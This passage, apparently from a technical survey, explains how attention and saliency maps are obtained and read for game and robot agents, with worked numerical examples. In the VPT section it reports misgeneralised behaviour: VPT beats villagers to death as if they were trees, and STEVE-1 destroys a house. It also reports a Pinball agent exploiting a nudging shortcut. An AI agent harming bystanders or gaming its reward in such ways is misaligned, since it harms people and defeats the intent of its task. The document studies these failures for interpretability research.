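| Convolutional, no attention | 6.90 | 2.19 | 9.26 | 4.69 |
| Attention | 5.33 | 3.85 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Attention with input masking | 6.81 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Sparse masked attention | 13.24 | 10.95 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

Horsch and colleagues also mapped the total attention each area received. On a Dodgeball training level, the plain attention agent attended to itself, its enemies and parts of the walls. The agent with input masking attended mainly to its surroundings, plus some wall features that could identify the level. The sparse agent attended only to its surroundings. On a new level, the sparse agent attended to the areas it was facing. The agent with input masking still attended to its surroundings, but the rest of its attention went to places with no apparent meaning.

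These are single frames judged by eye, and the training penalty forces the sparse agent's map to be small whether or not it covers the right areas. The returns on new levels are better evidence that the map covers the right areas in Dodgeball. In Maze, the sparse agent's return was 9.77 on training levels but only 5.41 on new ones, so a tidy map is not enough to show that an agent will do well on new levels. An inspector who wants to know how an agent will behave on new levels should therefore make maps on those levels and compare them with maps from the training levels.

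## Obtaining and reading attention in transformer agents

A transformer processes a list of vectors, called tokens, through many attention layers. In an agent, a token can represent a patch of the screen, a past frame, a word of an instruction or an action that the network is still computing. Each layer computes attention once for each token, using that token's own query, and adds the result to the token. The next layer takes the updated tokens as input.

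The attention agent of Mott and colleagues produces four maps per frame, one for each head. A transformer produces one for every combination of layer, head and query. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent with 7 layers of 8 heads each that plays an online strategy game. Its input divides the board into 64 patches, so the patches alone supply 7 × 8 × 64 = 3,584 maps per turn. Any published map is therefore one of many, and readers need to know how the researchers chose it.

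A transformer also lacks the bottleneck that made the maps of Mott and colleagues fairly trustworthy. Each token keeps its own content alongside what it receives through attention, so information can reach the output without appearing in a given map. Attention also mixes information over longer distances than convolution does, because a patch token can hold information from anywhere on the screen after a single attention layer. By a late layer, the token at the door's position may contain more information about the key than about the door.

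### Choosing the query, the layer and the head

The meaning of an attention map depends on which token supplies the query. If the agent has tokens for its actions, their attention shows where the network gets information while it computes the next move. The attention of a token used for the value estimate shows where the network gets information while it predicts how well the agent will do. The attention of a patch of bare floor mostly shows how the network builds its representation of that floor.

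There is no standard choice of layer and head. Three recent robotics papers each do something different. Their policies learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but the attention layers work in the same way as in a game agent. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) uses layer 15 of a 16-layer network and keeps, for every image patch, the largest weight that any action token gives it. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Copper-Policy*, take one layer and average over all its heads and queries:

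$$m_p = \frac{1}{HQ}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} A_{hqp}$$

Here $A_{hqp}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $p$ for query $q$, $H$ is the number of heads and $Q$ the number of queries.

Averaging attention across heads can hide the one an inspector is looking for. Suppose a guard walks through the maze and the screen has only four patches. Head A's attention moves with the guard from the left patch to the middle one. Head B puts most of its weight on a corner of the wall, whatever happens.

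| Patch | Head A, frame 1 | Head A, frame 2 | Head B, both frames | Average, frame 1 | Average, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Corner | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

When the heads are averaged, the corner is the brightest patch in both frames, so a viewer would conclude that the agent mainly attends to a piece of wall. The guard's patch is even dimmer if more heads behave like B. With seven heads like B and one like A, the guard's patch has an average weight of 0.13, compared with 0.06 for an empty patch and 0.76 for the corner.

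Taking the maximum over the heads keeps the guard visible, with 0.70 on his patch against 0.85 on the corner. However, a single outlier head is enough to make a patch bright, and the map no longer shows how many heads attend strongly to it. It is safer to draw all the heads separately for a few frames, choose one, and label every later map with its number.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, used measurements to choose among attention heads. They wanted to know which object a robot arm was about to handle, so that a safety filter could treat everything else as an obstacle. They logged every head's attention over four episodes and computed each head's average attention on the relevant object, which was the target while the arm was reaching and the destination while it was placing. Only a few heads scored high, and the best was head 3 in layer 12.

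A search over many heads always produces a top scorer, so that head has to be tested on other episodes. Park and colleagues tested theirs on 80 episodes from a different set of tasks, 44 of them successful. Early in the episode, attention on the target, relative to its size in the image, separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success has a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Attention on the destination, which did not matter yet, gave an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. The head evidently responds to the object that the robot should be handling and not just to any prominent object. The method needs a list of candidate objects and the correct one for each moment, so it can only find heads that fit a hypothesis the inspector already has.

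To draw each map, Feng and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the camera image, optionally smooth it, and rescale it so that the smallest weight gets the darkest colour and the largest the brightest. This rescaling makes attention look equally selective in every map. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 256 patches gives each a weight of 0.0039. A map whose weights run from 0.0038 to 0.0040 is therefore almost even, but it fills the same range of colours as one whose weights run from 0 to 0.5. A fixed colour scale, in multiples of the weight each patch would get under even attention, avoids the problem.

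Feng and colleagues publish a second kind of heat map, which shows how similar each patch is to the visual tokens that the policy receives. They compute this map afterwards with their own softmax, and readers can distinguish it from an attention map only by its label, "representation map".

### Getting the weights out

Ordinary attention code stores the weights as a matrix in memory, so the inspector only has to save them. Many current networks use faster code that never stores this matrix. With three cameras of 256 patches each, as in one of the robot policies below, the image tokens alone produce 768 × 768, or about 590,000, weights per head and layer. FlashAttention, the best-known fast version, splits the queries, keys and values into blocks and builds up the weighted sums block by block. According to *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced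 Search* (2026), FlashAttention keeps a single number per query, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials in the softmax.

For an inspection of recorded episodes, the easiest solution is to switch the fast code off and accept the delay. Park and colleagues could not do this, because their robot acted 20 times per second. They left the fast code alone and recomputed the one map they needed:

1. Attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's input, to each attention module.
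2. Run the policy as usual.
3. For the chosen layer, multiply the saved inputs by the layer's own weight matrices. This gives the queries of the action tokens and the keys of the patches from one camera.
4. Apply the position encoding again. The network uses rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence, so this step needs the token's place in the full sequence and not its place among the patches.
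5. Match keys to heads. The network saves memory by letting several heads share one set of keys (grouped-query attention), so the shared keys have to be copied for each head.
6. Compute $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)$ for the chosen head.

The extraction took 0.8 milliseconds, against 243 for a run of the policy itself.

The last step of the recipe can mislead because its softmax runs only over the patches of one camera, while the network's own softmax also runs over the other tokens that the query can read. Suppose a ghost's patch scores 2, a floor patch 0 and a word of the instruction 4. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 54.6, so the network gives the ghost a weight of 7.39/62.99 = 0.12, but a softmax over the two patches gives it 0.88. The ratio between the patches is still correct, so the map shows which object in the image gets the most attention, but you can't tell from it that the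 head was hardly reading the image. Where the code exposes the number that FlashAttention keeps for each query, here $\ln 62.99 = 4.14$, the true weight can be computed as $e^{s_i - 4.14}$. For the ghost, this is $e^{2-4.14} = 0.12$.

A compromise is to run ordinary attention in the layers of interest and fast attention everywhere else. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for models that reason in text about an image. It saves memory by storing attention weights mainly from layers 11 to 20, at half the usual precision.

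Whichever method an inspector uses, it helps to run a single frame with ordinary attention and compare the numbers. A map recomputed without the position encoding will still show a smooth pattern of bright and dark patches, so the mistake isn't visible in the picture.

### Attention sinks

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the corner in the invented example. The paper describes the team's entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot does housework. To understand failures, the team drew the attention of the action tokens over the robot's three camera images at every step. The maps were almost useless because the same few cells lit up in all three cameras and in every frame, and the average maps of different episodes correlated at 0.97.

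The 12 cells with the most attention received 31.9% of all image attention. Each of the three camera images has 256 cells, so these make up less than 5% of the cells, even if the count covers the same 12 positions in all three images. A single cell received up to 29% of the attention on the right wrist camera.

Larchenko and colleagues traced this to the pretrained vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into tokens. The encoder adds a learned vector to each cell to mark its position, and a few of these vectors were much longer than the rest. The longest had a length of 313, against an average of 22. The tokens of such cells serve as attention sinks. An attention head must distribute its weight even when no token is useful to it, and after training that weight went to these cells. The image information in the cells was lost. Earlier research had found the same effect in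 vision transformers and language models.

The team gave the network other places to put surplus attention. They added 8 empty tokens, called registers, to the vision encoder for each camera, and 12 more spare tokens in later parts of the network. They also gave every attention layer a built-in sink, an extra key that belongs to no token and has a learned score. These additions were not enough, as early in the main training run the bright cells had not changed and the registers had barely moved.

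They then edited the network midway through training, copying the oversized position vectors into the registers and replacing each affected cell's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers. In one example, attention stays on the bag of popcorn the robot is reaching for.

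The published before and after pictures come from different tasks and use different colour scales, so they don't measure how much the maps improved. The disappearance of a pattern that had been the same in every frame is still convincing evidence that they did improve. Larchenko and colleagues did not train a version without these changes, and they report no evidence that the changes raised the robot's success rate.

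An inspector who cannot retrain the agent can still look for sinks by averaging the maps over many frames from different episodes and seeing which cells stay bright whatever the frame contains. In games, a score display or an inventory bar also stays in one place, and it may well be useful to the agent. In the robot's case, the same cells were bright in three cameras with different views, so the content could not be the reason. In a game with a single screen, the inspector can blank the suspect cell instead. If it stays bright, it is probably a sink. Sinks can be left out of the picture to make the rest readable, as long as the caption gives the share of attention they took.

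### A head that narrows down the enemy's position

In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them. Straka and colleagues' agent learned the game by playing against itself, with no reward except for winning or losing. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server, and beat the player the community regards as the best ever 189 games to 67.

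Straka and colleagues were curious whether any of its 56 heads would make sense to a human. For most of them the answer was no. Many heads also seemed to change their function when the situation changed, for instance at the first contact with the enemy. One head was different, number 4 in layer 5 (counting both from zero). They drew its attention from the value token to the 64 board patches during one game:

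- At turn 1, the attention forms a broad band around the agent's starting position. The rules put the two generals at least 17 steps apart, so the band fits the places where the enemy general could be.
- At turn 44, just after the first contact, the attention covers about a third of the map, with three prominent candidate regions.
- At turn 55, it has concentrated around one patch, although the agent has not seen the enemy again. Straka and colleagues suggest that the absence of an attack may count against the closer candidates, since an enemy starting there could already have arrived.
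- At turn 233, the agent can see the general, and the attention sits on its patch.

Four snapshots chosen from one game are weak evidence, so the head's brightest patch was also compared with the general's true position in 2,048 games, or 1.5 million turns.

| Phase of the game | Brightest patch is the general's | Within one patch of it | Average distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
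| After contact, general not yet seen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |

A random guess would hit the right patch 1.6% of the time and come within one patch 12% of the time.

The middle row is the most informative. Once the agent has seen the general, its location is part of the input, so 94% mostly shows that the head can read the input. Before that, the agent has to infer the location, and 32% is twenty times the rate of a random guess. But random guessing is a weak baseline. A simple rule of guessing near the place of first contact, subject to the minimum distance, would also beat it easily, and comparing the head with such a rule would show how much the head adds. Straka and colleagues also ranked all 56 heads by their average attention to the general's patch, and this head came first.

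They conclude that the head plausibly represents where the general could be, but caution that the results "do not establish its causal role in the policy". The caution matters because the attention comes from the value token, whose most direct use is presumably to estimate the chance of winning. The map would look the same if the agent directed its armies with information from other heads.

### Attention over past frames in a Minecraft agent

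VPT is an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a world made of blocks. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of human play, then through reinforcement learning on one long task, making a diamond pickaxe. It succeeds in about 2% of episodes. Success takes 3 to 10 minutes, but VPT's memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) investigated how it keeps track of where it is in the task.

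VPT has 4 attention layers with 16 heads each, which attend to past frames instead of screen patches. Jucys and colleagues plotted the attention weights with game time on the horizontal axis and the 128 memory positions on the vertical axis. A horizontal line in these plots means the agent always attends to a frame of the same age, such as the previous one. A diagonal line means it keeps attending to one frame as that frame gets older.

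To see all 64 heads at once, Jucys and colleagues took the maximum over the heads for each point. The plot has a thick horizontal band for the last three or four frames, and diagonals for a few key-frames further back. The key-frames include frames showing a block of dirt or cobblestone just after the agent destroyed it, and the message that appears when the agent has made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames describe the immediate past and the key-frames mark the stage of the task, though they call this speculative. Because the plot shows the maximum over 64 heads, a single head can produce a diagonal.

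Separate plots show what some heads do. Head 0.8 (layer 0, head 8) attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open, and head 2.2 switches to the current frame when the agent looks up to reach higher logs. Head 1.2 mostly attends to every fourth frame. This pattern remained when the researchers showed the agent the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, so it comes from the network rather than from the agent's arm, which swings in a four-frame cycle while it chops.

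### What interventions on VPT added

These findings describe where the agent looks in its memory. Evidence of how the memory affects its behaviour came from changing the input or the network. When Jucys and colleagues reset the memory at every step, VPT barely reached a tree and chopped one log, and it never crafted anything. It needs its memory even when a person could tell from a single frame what comes next. But the reset removes both the recent frames and the key-frames, so it doesn't test the idea about key-frames.

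Another intervention replaced only the 50th frame of an episode with a picture of the open inventory. Head 0.1 focused on this frame for most of the time it stayed in memory. Even after the frame had dropped out, the action probabilities differed by about 0.1%, because later frames had picked up some of its content. The agent's memory therefore reaches slightly further back than its attention maps can show.

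A third test replaced 128 frames with plain red, which wipes the agent's memory completely. The attention maps revealed little, but the action probabilities were more informative. The agent was in front of a tree, and the probability of attacking it returned to nearly 100% within a few frames. The choice of where to turn the camera, which was less certain, took much longer to recover.

In the largest experiment, the researchers looked for parts of the attention layers that control the attack action. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so the 64 heads output 8,192 in total. The researchers recorded a 300-frame episode, and for every frame they set each of the 8,192 outputs to zero in turn and recomputed the action probabilities. In the frame they show in detail, the most influential outputs in the lowest layer belong to head 0.9. An earlier study of VPT had also singled out this head and found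 that disabling it did not stop the agent from completing its task.

Over the whole episode, zeroing a single output had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain, not when its probability of attacking was near 0% or 100%. Arithmetic could partly explain this. If a change lowers the score for attacking by 1 relative to the alternatives, a probability of 50% falls to 27%, but a probability of 99.99% falls only to 99.97%. Jucys and colleagues argue against this explanation because the logarithm of the probability behaves in almost the same way. The logarithm reveals small changes near 0%, and they did see some effect there. But near 100% it is as insensitive as the probability itself, so arithmetic could still explain the lack of effect when the agent is sure of attacking. Changes hidden in this way don't affect behaviour, since the agent attacks regardless, but an inspector who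 tests a head only on confident frames may wrongly dismiss it. Zeroing one output at a time can also miss a function that several outputs share.

#### The villager under the leaves

The study's best-known result came from changing VPT's surroundings, not from reading its attention. Vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features, so Jucys and colleagues tested whether VPT would mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked villagers who stood under trees, but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then fixed a villager in place with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

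They class this as goal misgeneralisation, though it could equally be a recognition error by an agent whose only goal is still wood. Their pictures of what the convolutional layers respond to fit a recognition error, since they show no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. Gradient saliency maps fit it less well, because slightly more saliency fell on the tree than on the villager when both were in view.

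The number of episodes matters because VPT draws its actions at random from its probabilities, so a single striking video can easily show rare behavior. In about 100 identical runs that placed it between two such villagers, the agent went left about half the time and right about half the time, and occasionally ignored both. In another test, the agent started with enough logs to craft with, but on the first try it threw them away and went looking for trees. The researchers needed over 500 episodes to see this happen again.

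Jucys and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by blocking the attack action unless its probability was at least 99%. That probability is often above 99.99% in front of a real tree. With this change, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig down through the grass.

They studied a single trained network and warn that a copy trained from a different random start might treat the villager differently. A brief trial with STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions, suggests that the problem is not limited to one network. When told to chop trees while standing in a village, STEVE-1 ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it.

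## Measuring how much attention each object receives

A map of a single frame is a poor guide to what an agent usually relies on. In Pinball, for example, the flippers may have no saliency in a frame because the ball is at the top of the table, so only a large number of frames can show that an agent consistently ignores them. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose maps showed no saliency on the flippers throughout the game. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, and it never needed the flippers.

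Single frames also leave the inspector too much choice, because a thousand maps will include a few that fit almost any story. Turning the maps into numbers avoids this:

1. Label the pixels of each object, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks.
2. Add up the map inside each label.
3. Average over a fixed set of frames and express each object's result as a share of the total. This is the attention profile.
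4. Repeat with the same frames for other agents, or for copies of the same agent saved during training.

In Atari games, Beylier and colleagues read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory and labelled static objects by their fixed place on the screen. Saulières describes an older approach, template matching, which finds objects by image recognition.

If total saliency varies between frames, averaging an object's share across frames can give a different result from summing the saliency first and then computing the share. Suppose the ball gets 8 of 10 units of saliency in one frame and 10 of 100 in the next. The average of the two shares is 45%, but the ball's share of the summed saliency is 18 of 110, or 16%, because the second frame has ten times as much total saliency.

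Using the same frames also allows paired comparisons. *STAR* (2026) measures a robot policy's gradient saliency inside the task object's region, with and without steering. Saliency is higher with steering in most pairs, so the higher average does not come from a few extreme scenes.

### Relevance propagation

Beylier and colleagues build their profile mainly on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output, such as the score of an action, back through the network to the pixels. At each step, a neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons one layer down according to how much each contributed:

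$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution to it from neuron $i$ in the layer below, usually the activation of $i$ times the connecting weight. The relevances of all pixels add up to the output.

Methods differ in how they treat negative contributions. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 12 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −1 from three neurons below. The formula above assigns those neurons 12, 4 and −4. A common variant counts only positive contributions and assigns 9, 3 and 0. Another doubles the positive part and subtracts the negative part once, which gives 18, 6 and −12. All three sets add up to 12. The choice between them is partly practical. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the doubling variant worked well on one image classifier,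 while the positive-only variant was more stable on a deeper one.

Beylier and colleagues used the positive-only variant for Atari and Pong, except in the layer that reads the pixels. There, they distributed relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone, so a pixel's brightness doesn't affect its share. A black pixel has a value of 0, so under the positive-only variant it contributes nothing and can never receive relevance.

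### How the attention profile works

The Atari agents of Beylier and colleagues all have the same network, with three convolutional layers, a layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. The calculation makes two passes for each input. The first carries relevance from the output down to the 512 neurons and keeps the smallest set $S$ that accounts for at least 90% of it. The second starts afresh from each kept neuron $k$ with a relevance of 1 and carries it down to the pixels. The profile value of an object $o$ is

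$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $R_k$ the neuron's relevance to the output, and $R^{(k)}_o$ the sum of the neuron's relevance over the object's pixels. As an example, imagine that two kept neurons have relevances of 6 and 3 out of a total of 10. The first draws 0.5 of its relevance from the bricks and 0.2 from the ball, and the second draws 0.1 and 0.6. The bricks then get 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3, and the ball gets 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.0.

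The set $X$ contains 50 labelled inputs of four consecutive frames each. The researchers let 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents play, took three inputs from each and kept 50 of the 60. Every input had to show all the objects without overlap. Varying the number of inputs from 5 to 200 changed the values but not the overall pattern, and using 50 kept the computing time low. The researchers also compared the fixed set with fresh inputs from each agent's own play in Breakout. For the DQN and QR-DQN agents, the fixed and fresh inputs gave different curves for part of training, but the final profiles agreed.

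The profile is the first of five parts in the researchers' procedure, and the other four reduce the risk of misreading it. Saliency methods react to an object's size, colour and edges, but much of this bias cancels in controlled comparisons, where two agents receive the same inputs. Tests of behaviour are necessary because a profile alone cannot show that the policy uses what the maps highlight. The researchers also compute the profile on the same inputs throughout training, so any change must come from the network's weights. Finally, they use other saliency methods to check whether a finding depends on the choice of method.

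An earlier version in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used 150 frames and averaged each object's relevance instead of adding it up. The average covers only pixels with non-zero relevance, so an object with two relevant pixels can score as high as one with a hundred.

The earlier version also had a second measure, combinatorial attention, which the profile lacks. It records which objects a neuron draws on together, counting an object if its average relevance exceeds a quarter of the neuron's highest. In Pong, the neurons mostly drew on the balls alone or on a ball together with one of the paddles. These combinations matter because an agent has to relate the ball's position to the paddle's, and a list of separate shares doesn't show whether a neuron uses both.

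### Breakout: attention to the bricks

The Breakout results come from ten training runs per algorithm. The agents with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to estimate the return of each action, while those with about 20%, A2C and PPO, train a policy directly. For the recolouring test, the researchers let each agent play ten episodes with the usual bricks and ten with recoloured ones every million training steps, and computed the relative change in reward:

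$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{recoloured}} - r_{\text{usual}}}{r_{\text{usual}}}$$

An agent whose score falls from 400 points to 20 has a $\Delta r$ of −0.95. The DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while the other two kinds of agent stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and wall changed a similar number of pixels but did no harm, so the drop in score is specific to changing the bricks.

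The profiles also show that, under all four algorithms, attention moved early on from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the scores improved much. The difference arose later, when the attention of DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks.

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the cause was the replay buffer, a store of past experience that both of these algorithms reuse in training. They trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. Attention to the bricks rose from around 25% with small buffers to around 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks than large-buffer agents with similar scores, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This is better evidence than the comparison of four algorithms because only the buffer size changes, but there were only three agents per setting.

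Attention to the bricks isn't necessarily a flaw. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed DQN agents through six Breakout training runs and found that relevance moved to the corners of the playing field late in training. By then the agents had learned to dig tunnels through the bricks there, which is a very efficient strategy.

The recolouring test is also limited because the agents receive greyscale images, so a new colour is just a new brightness to them. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 agents to point at targets or follow them with a simulated arm, then varied the brightness of the scene. Agents trained with black objects often did well in training but failed after small changes. Agents were more robust when the order of brightness stayed the same, for example when the target remained darker than the background. The Breakout agents may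 likewise have failed because their filters were tuned to one shade of grey, rather than because their decisions depended on which bricks were left. Testing several colours, including some that preserve the order of brightness, would help separate the two explanations.

The algorithms also had distinct profiles in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers tested this with a statistic, $R$, that is 0 when profiles from different algorithms are no further apart than profiles from the same one, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. $R$ ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, with 40 agents per game. The algorithms used different settings, such as a discount factor of 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for the others, so the learning rule may not be the only cause of the differences.

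### Custom Pong: attention to an unrewarded ball

In the second study, Beylier and colleagues changed the reward instead of the algorithm. They programmed three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on each. The standard version has one ball. The distractor version adds a second ball that brings no reward. In the dual version, the agent gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it.

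After training, attention followed the reward. Agents from the distractor version concentrated on the first ball, while agents from the dual version shifted toward the second. With 50 agents per version, the statistic $R$ was 0.97. When the researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained new agents, the preferences remained, so they did not depend on brightness.

Agents from the distractor version still paid some attention to the unrewarded ball. To find out whether this affected their play, the researchers set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. They tested 20 agents per version. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and those from the distractor version sometimes hit the unrewarded ball and so missed the rewarded one.

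Some of the agents' attention to the second ball may have been useful, however. Both balls start in the middle of the screen and move in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so until one hits a paddle, the first ball's position can be inferred from the second's. The opponent's paddle also indicates the first ball's height, because the program moves the paddle to match it. Attention to this paddle rose before attention to the agent's own paddle, which rose late and coincided with better scores. An agent can attend to one object as a substitute for another, as the Atari agents did when they inferred the ball's height from the opponent.

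In the 2024 paper, attention profiles showed that agents from the dual version paid more attention to the displayed scores than the others did. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf therefore repeated the two-ball test with every combination of scores, from 0 to 20 for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent. They found that the display influenced which ball the agents chose, even though it might seem irrelevant to steering. One group mostly hit the first ball until its own score approached 40 (the game ends at 41), then tended to switch to the second. Another group's choice depended on whether the opponent had more than 10 points.

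*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from driving. It compares three simulated driving agents with the same network and training data. Here the profile consists of attention weights averaged over heads and queries. An agent with penalties only for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights gave 7.1% of its attention to the planned route. With an added reward for following the route, the share was 33.5%. A third agent, which also had penalties for getting too close to other vehicles, gave the route 16.4%. The pattern makes sense, but the 7.1% figure comes from only 3 driving scenes, compared with 50 for the others, and the analysis covers only one trained agent per reward.

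### Button pressing: body sense and sight

The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent has 4 seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matches the colour on a display. It receives images and proprioception (the body's sense of its own position and movement), the latter as numbers such as joint angles and forces. The profile treats each of these channels as an object.

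The agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected overfitting, because if the buttons never move, an agent can memorise the arm movement for each one and then needs to look at the display but not at the buttons. They trained new agents on a version in which the buttons shifted randomly by 10 cm, and these agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents per group).

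The result fits the suspicion, but the two groups also differ in performance. Agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4, while those with moving buttons scored −4.5 and had clearly not mastered the task, so their attention profile may partly reflect incomplete learning. When the researchers repeated the analysis with gradient saliency, attention to the buttons was again higher on average, but the difference was no longer conclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones, which should then press in the wrong places.

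### Correcting for the size of an object

A large object collects more saliency than a small one even if the agent has no preference for it. The usual correction divides an object's share of attention by its share of the area. Here is an invented profile for a Breakout agent:

| Object | Share of attention | Share of labelled pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Ball | 10% | 1% | 10 |
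| Paddle | 15% | 4% | 3.75 |
| Score display and wall | 15% | 65% | 0.23 |

The bricks get twice the attention expected from their area, but the ball gets five times as much attention per pixel as the bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the same idea, dividing the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average over the whole frame. In a transformer, the number of tokens replaces area. In the driving agent with all the rewards, the road took up 71% of the tokens and received 52% of the attention, a ratio of 0.73, while the route had a ratio of about 4.6.

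The correction does not affect comparisons between agents that receive the same frames. If one agent has 60% of its attention on the bricks and another has 20%, the ratios are 2.0 and 0.67, and the first is still three times the second.

Within one profile, the ratio can mislead in several ways. Labelling errors distort it more for small objects. If the label of a 3 by 3 ball is one pixel too wide on every side, it covers 25 pixels instead of 9, and the ratio can fall by almost two thirds. A large object gets a low ratio if the agent needs only part of it, such as the lower edge of the wall of bricks. The ratio is a poor predictor of what happens when an entire object changes, because that depends on the object's total influence, not its influence per pixel. Empty tokens can also lower the ratio. The driving network reserves 40 tokens for the eight nearest road users, and the published shares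 imply a ratio of only 0.39 for them. Some of those tokens may have been empty, so the low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the network neglects other traffic.

The untrained network is another baseline. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in custom Pong, its share of attention was much higher even before training, so this part of the effect comes from the measurement. During training, attention to the paddles fell, whereas it rose slightly in the normal game, which suggests a real change of strategy. Subtracting the untrained profile from the trained one removes some of the combined bias from size, brightness and edges.

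### Timing, breadth and rate of change

An average over frames doesn't show when an object receives attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues tested whether their driving agents attend more to other road users when a collision is near. For the agent with the full set of rewards, the correlation between risk and attention was 0.088 across all 3,676 time steps, but averaged 0.291 when computed within each scene. Scenes differ in their usual levels of risk and attention, and pooling them mixes these differences with the agent's reactions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of pooling, because the second figure leaves out 19 scenes in which the risk hardly changed. Still, it is better to compute correlations within episodes first when studying an agent's reactions.

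Other summaries need no labels. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proposes attention diversity, which measures how broad an area an agent attends to, and attention change rate, which measures how much its attention shifts over time. The study compared five agents on the platform game CoinRun. Three were curiosity-driven, meaning they also rewarded themselves for reaching states they could not yet predict well. Their saliency maps covered 33% to 38% of the screen, compared with 31.5% for PPO and 28.1% for DQN. Pandev concludes that curiosity broadens attention, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small and the study used only one game and reported no variation between training runs.

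The paper gives no formula for either measure. Entropy is a standard measure of breadth, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of attention on object or region $c$. It is 0 when all attention falls on one object and highest when all shares are equal. For the rate of change, one can take half the sum of the absolute differences between two profiles, so a move from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60% gives 0.2.

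The breadth of attention does not show whether it is in the right place. An agent with 90% of its attention on the ball and 10% on the wall has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as an agent with these shares reversed. A broad map also does not necessarily mean that the agent is well informed. Pandev describes the attention of the DQN agent, which hardly learned the game, as narrow in some passages and diffuse in others. In the driving study, attention moved from the road, which had the largest share, to other vehicles as danger increased. Entropy rose slightly, from 1.77 to 1.80 bits, which could be mistaken for a loss of focus.

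The rate of change is ambiguous for a different reason. If an agent's attention follows a moving ball perfectly, its pixel map changes in every frame while its object profile stays the same. A high rate of change in the pixel map can therefore reflect a fast ball, an agent that shifts its attention flexibly, or noise.

### Fixed labels, overlapping objects and conflicting methods

A profile contains only what the inspector labelled. If the agent relies on a patch of background, the profile won't include it unless the background has its own entry. Distances and speeds are even harder to label because they don't belong to any one object. The profile also depends on how finely the objects are labelled. Beylier and colleagues labelled the same 100 images of a driving task at four levels of detail, from four large objects to every single geometric part, and then introduced errors into the labels.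 Coarse profiles were affected most when a label was missing, and the finest one when labels were swapped. At the finest level, the parts may also be too small for the saliency map to resolve.

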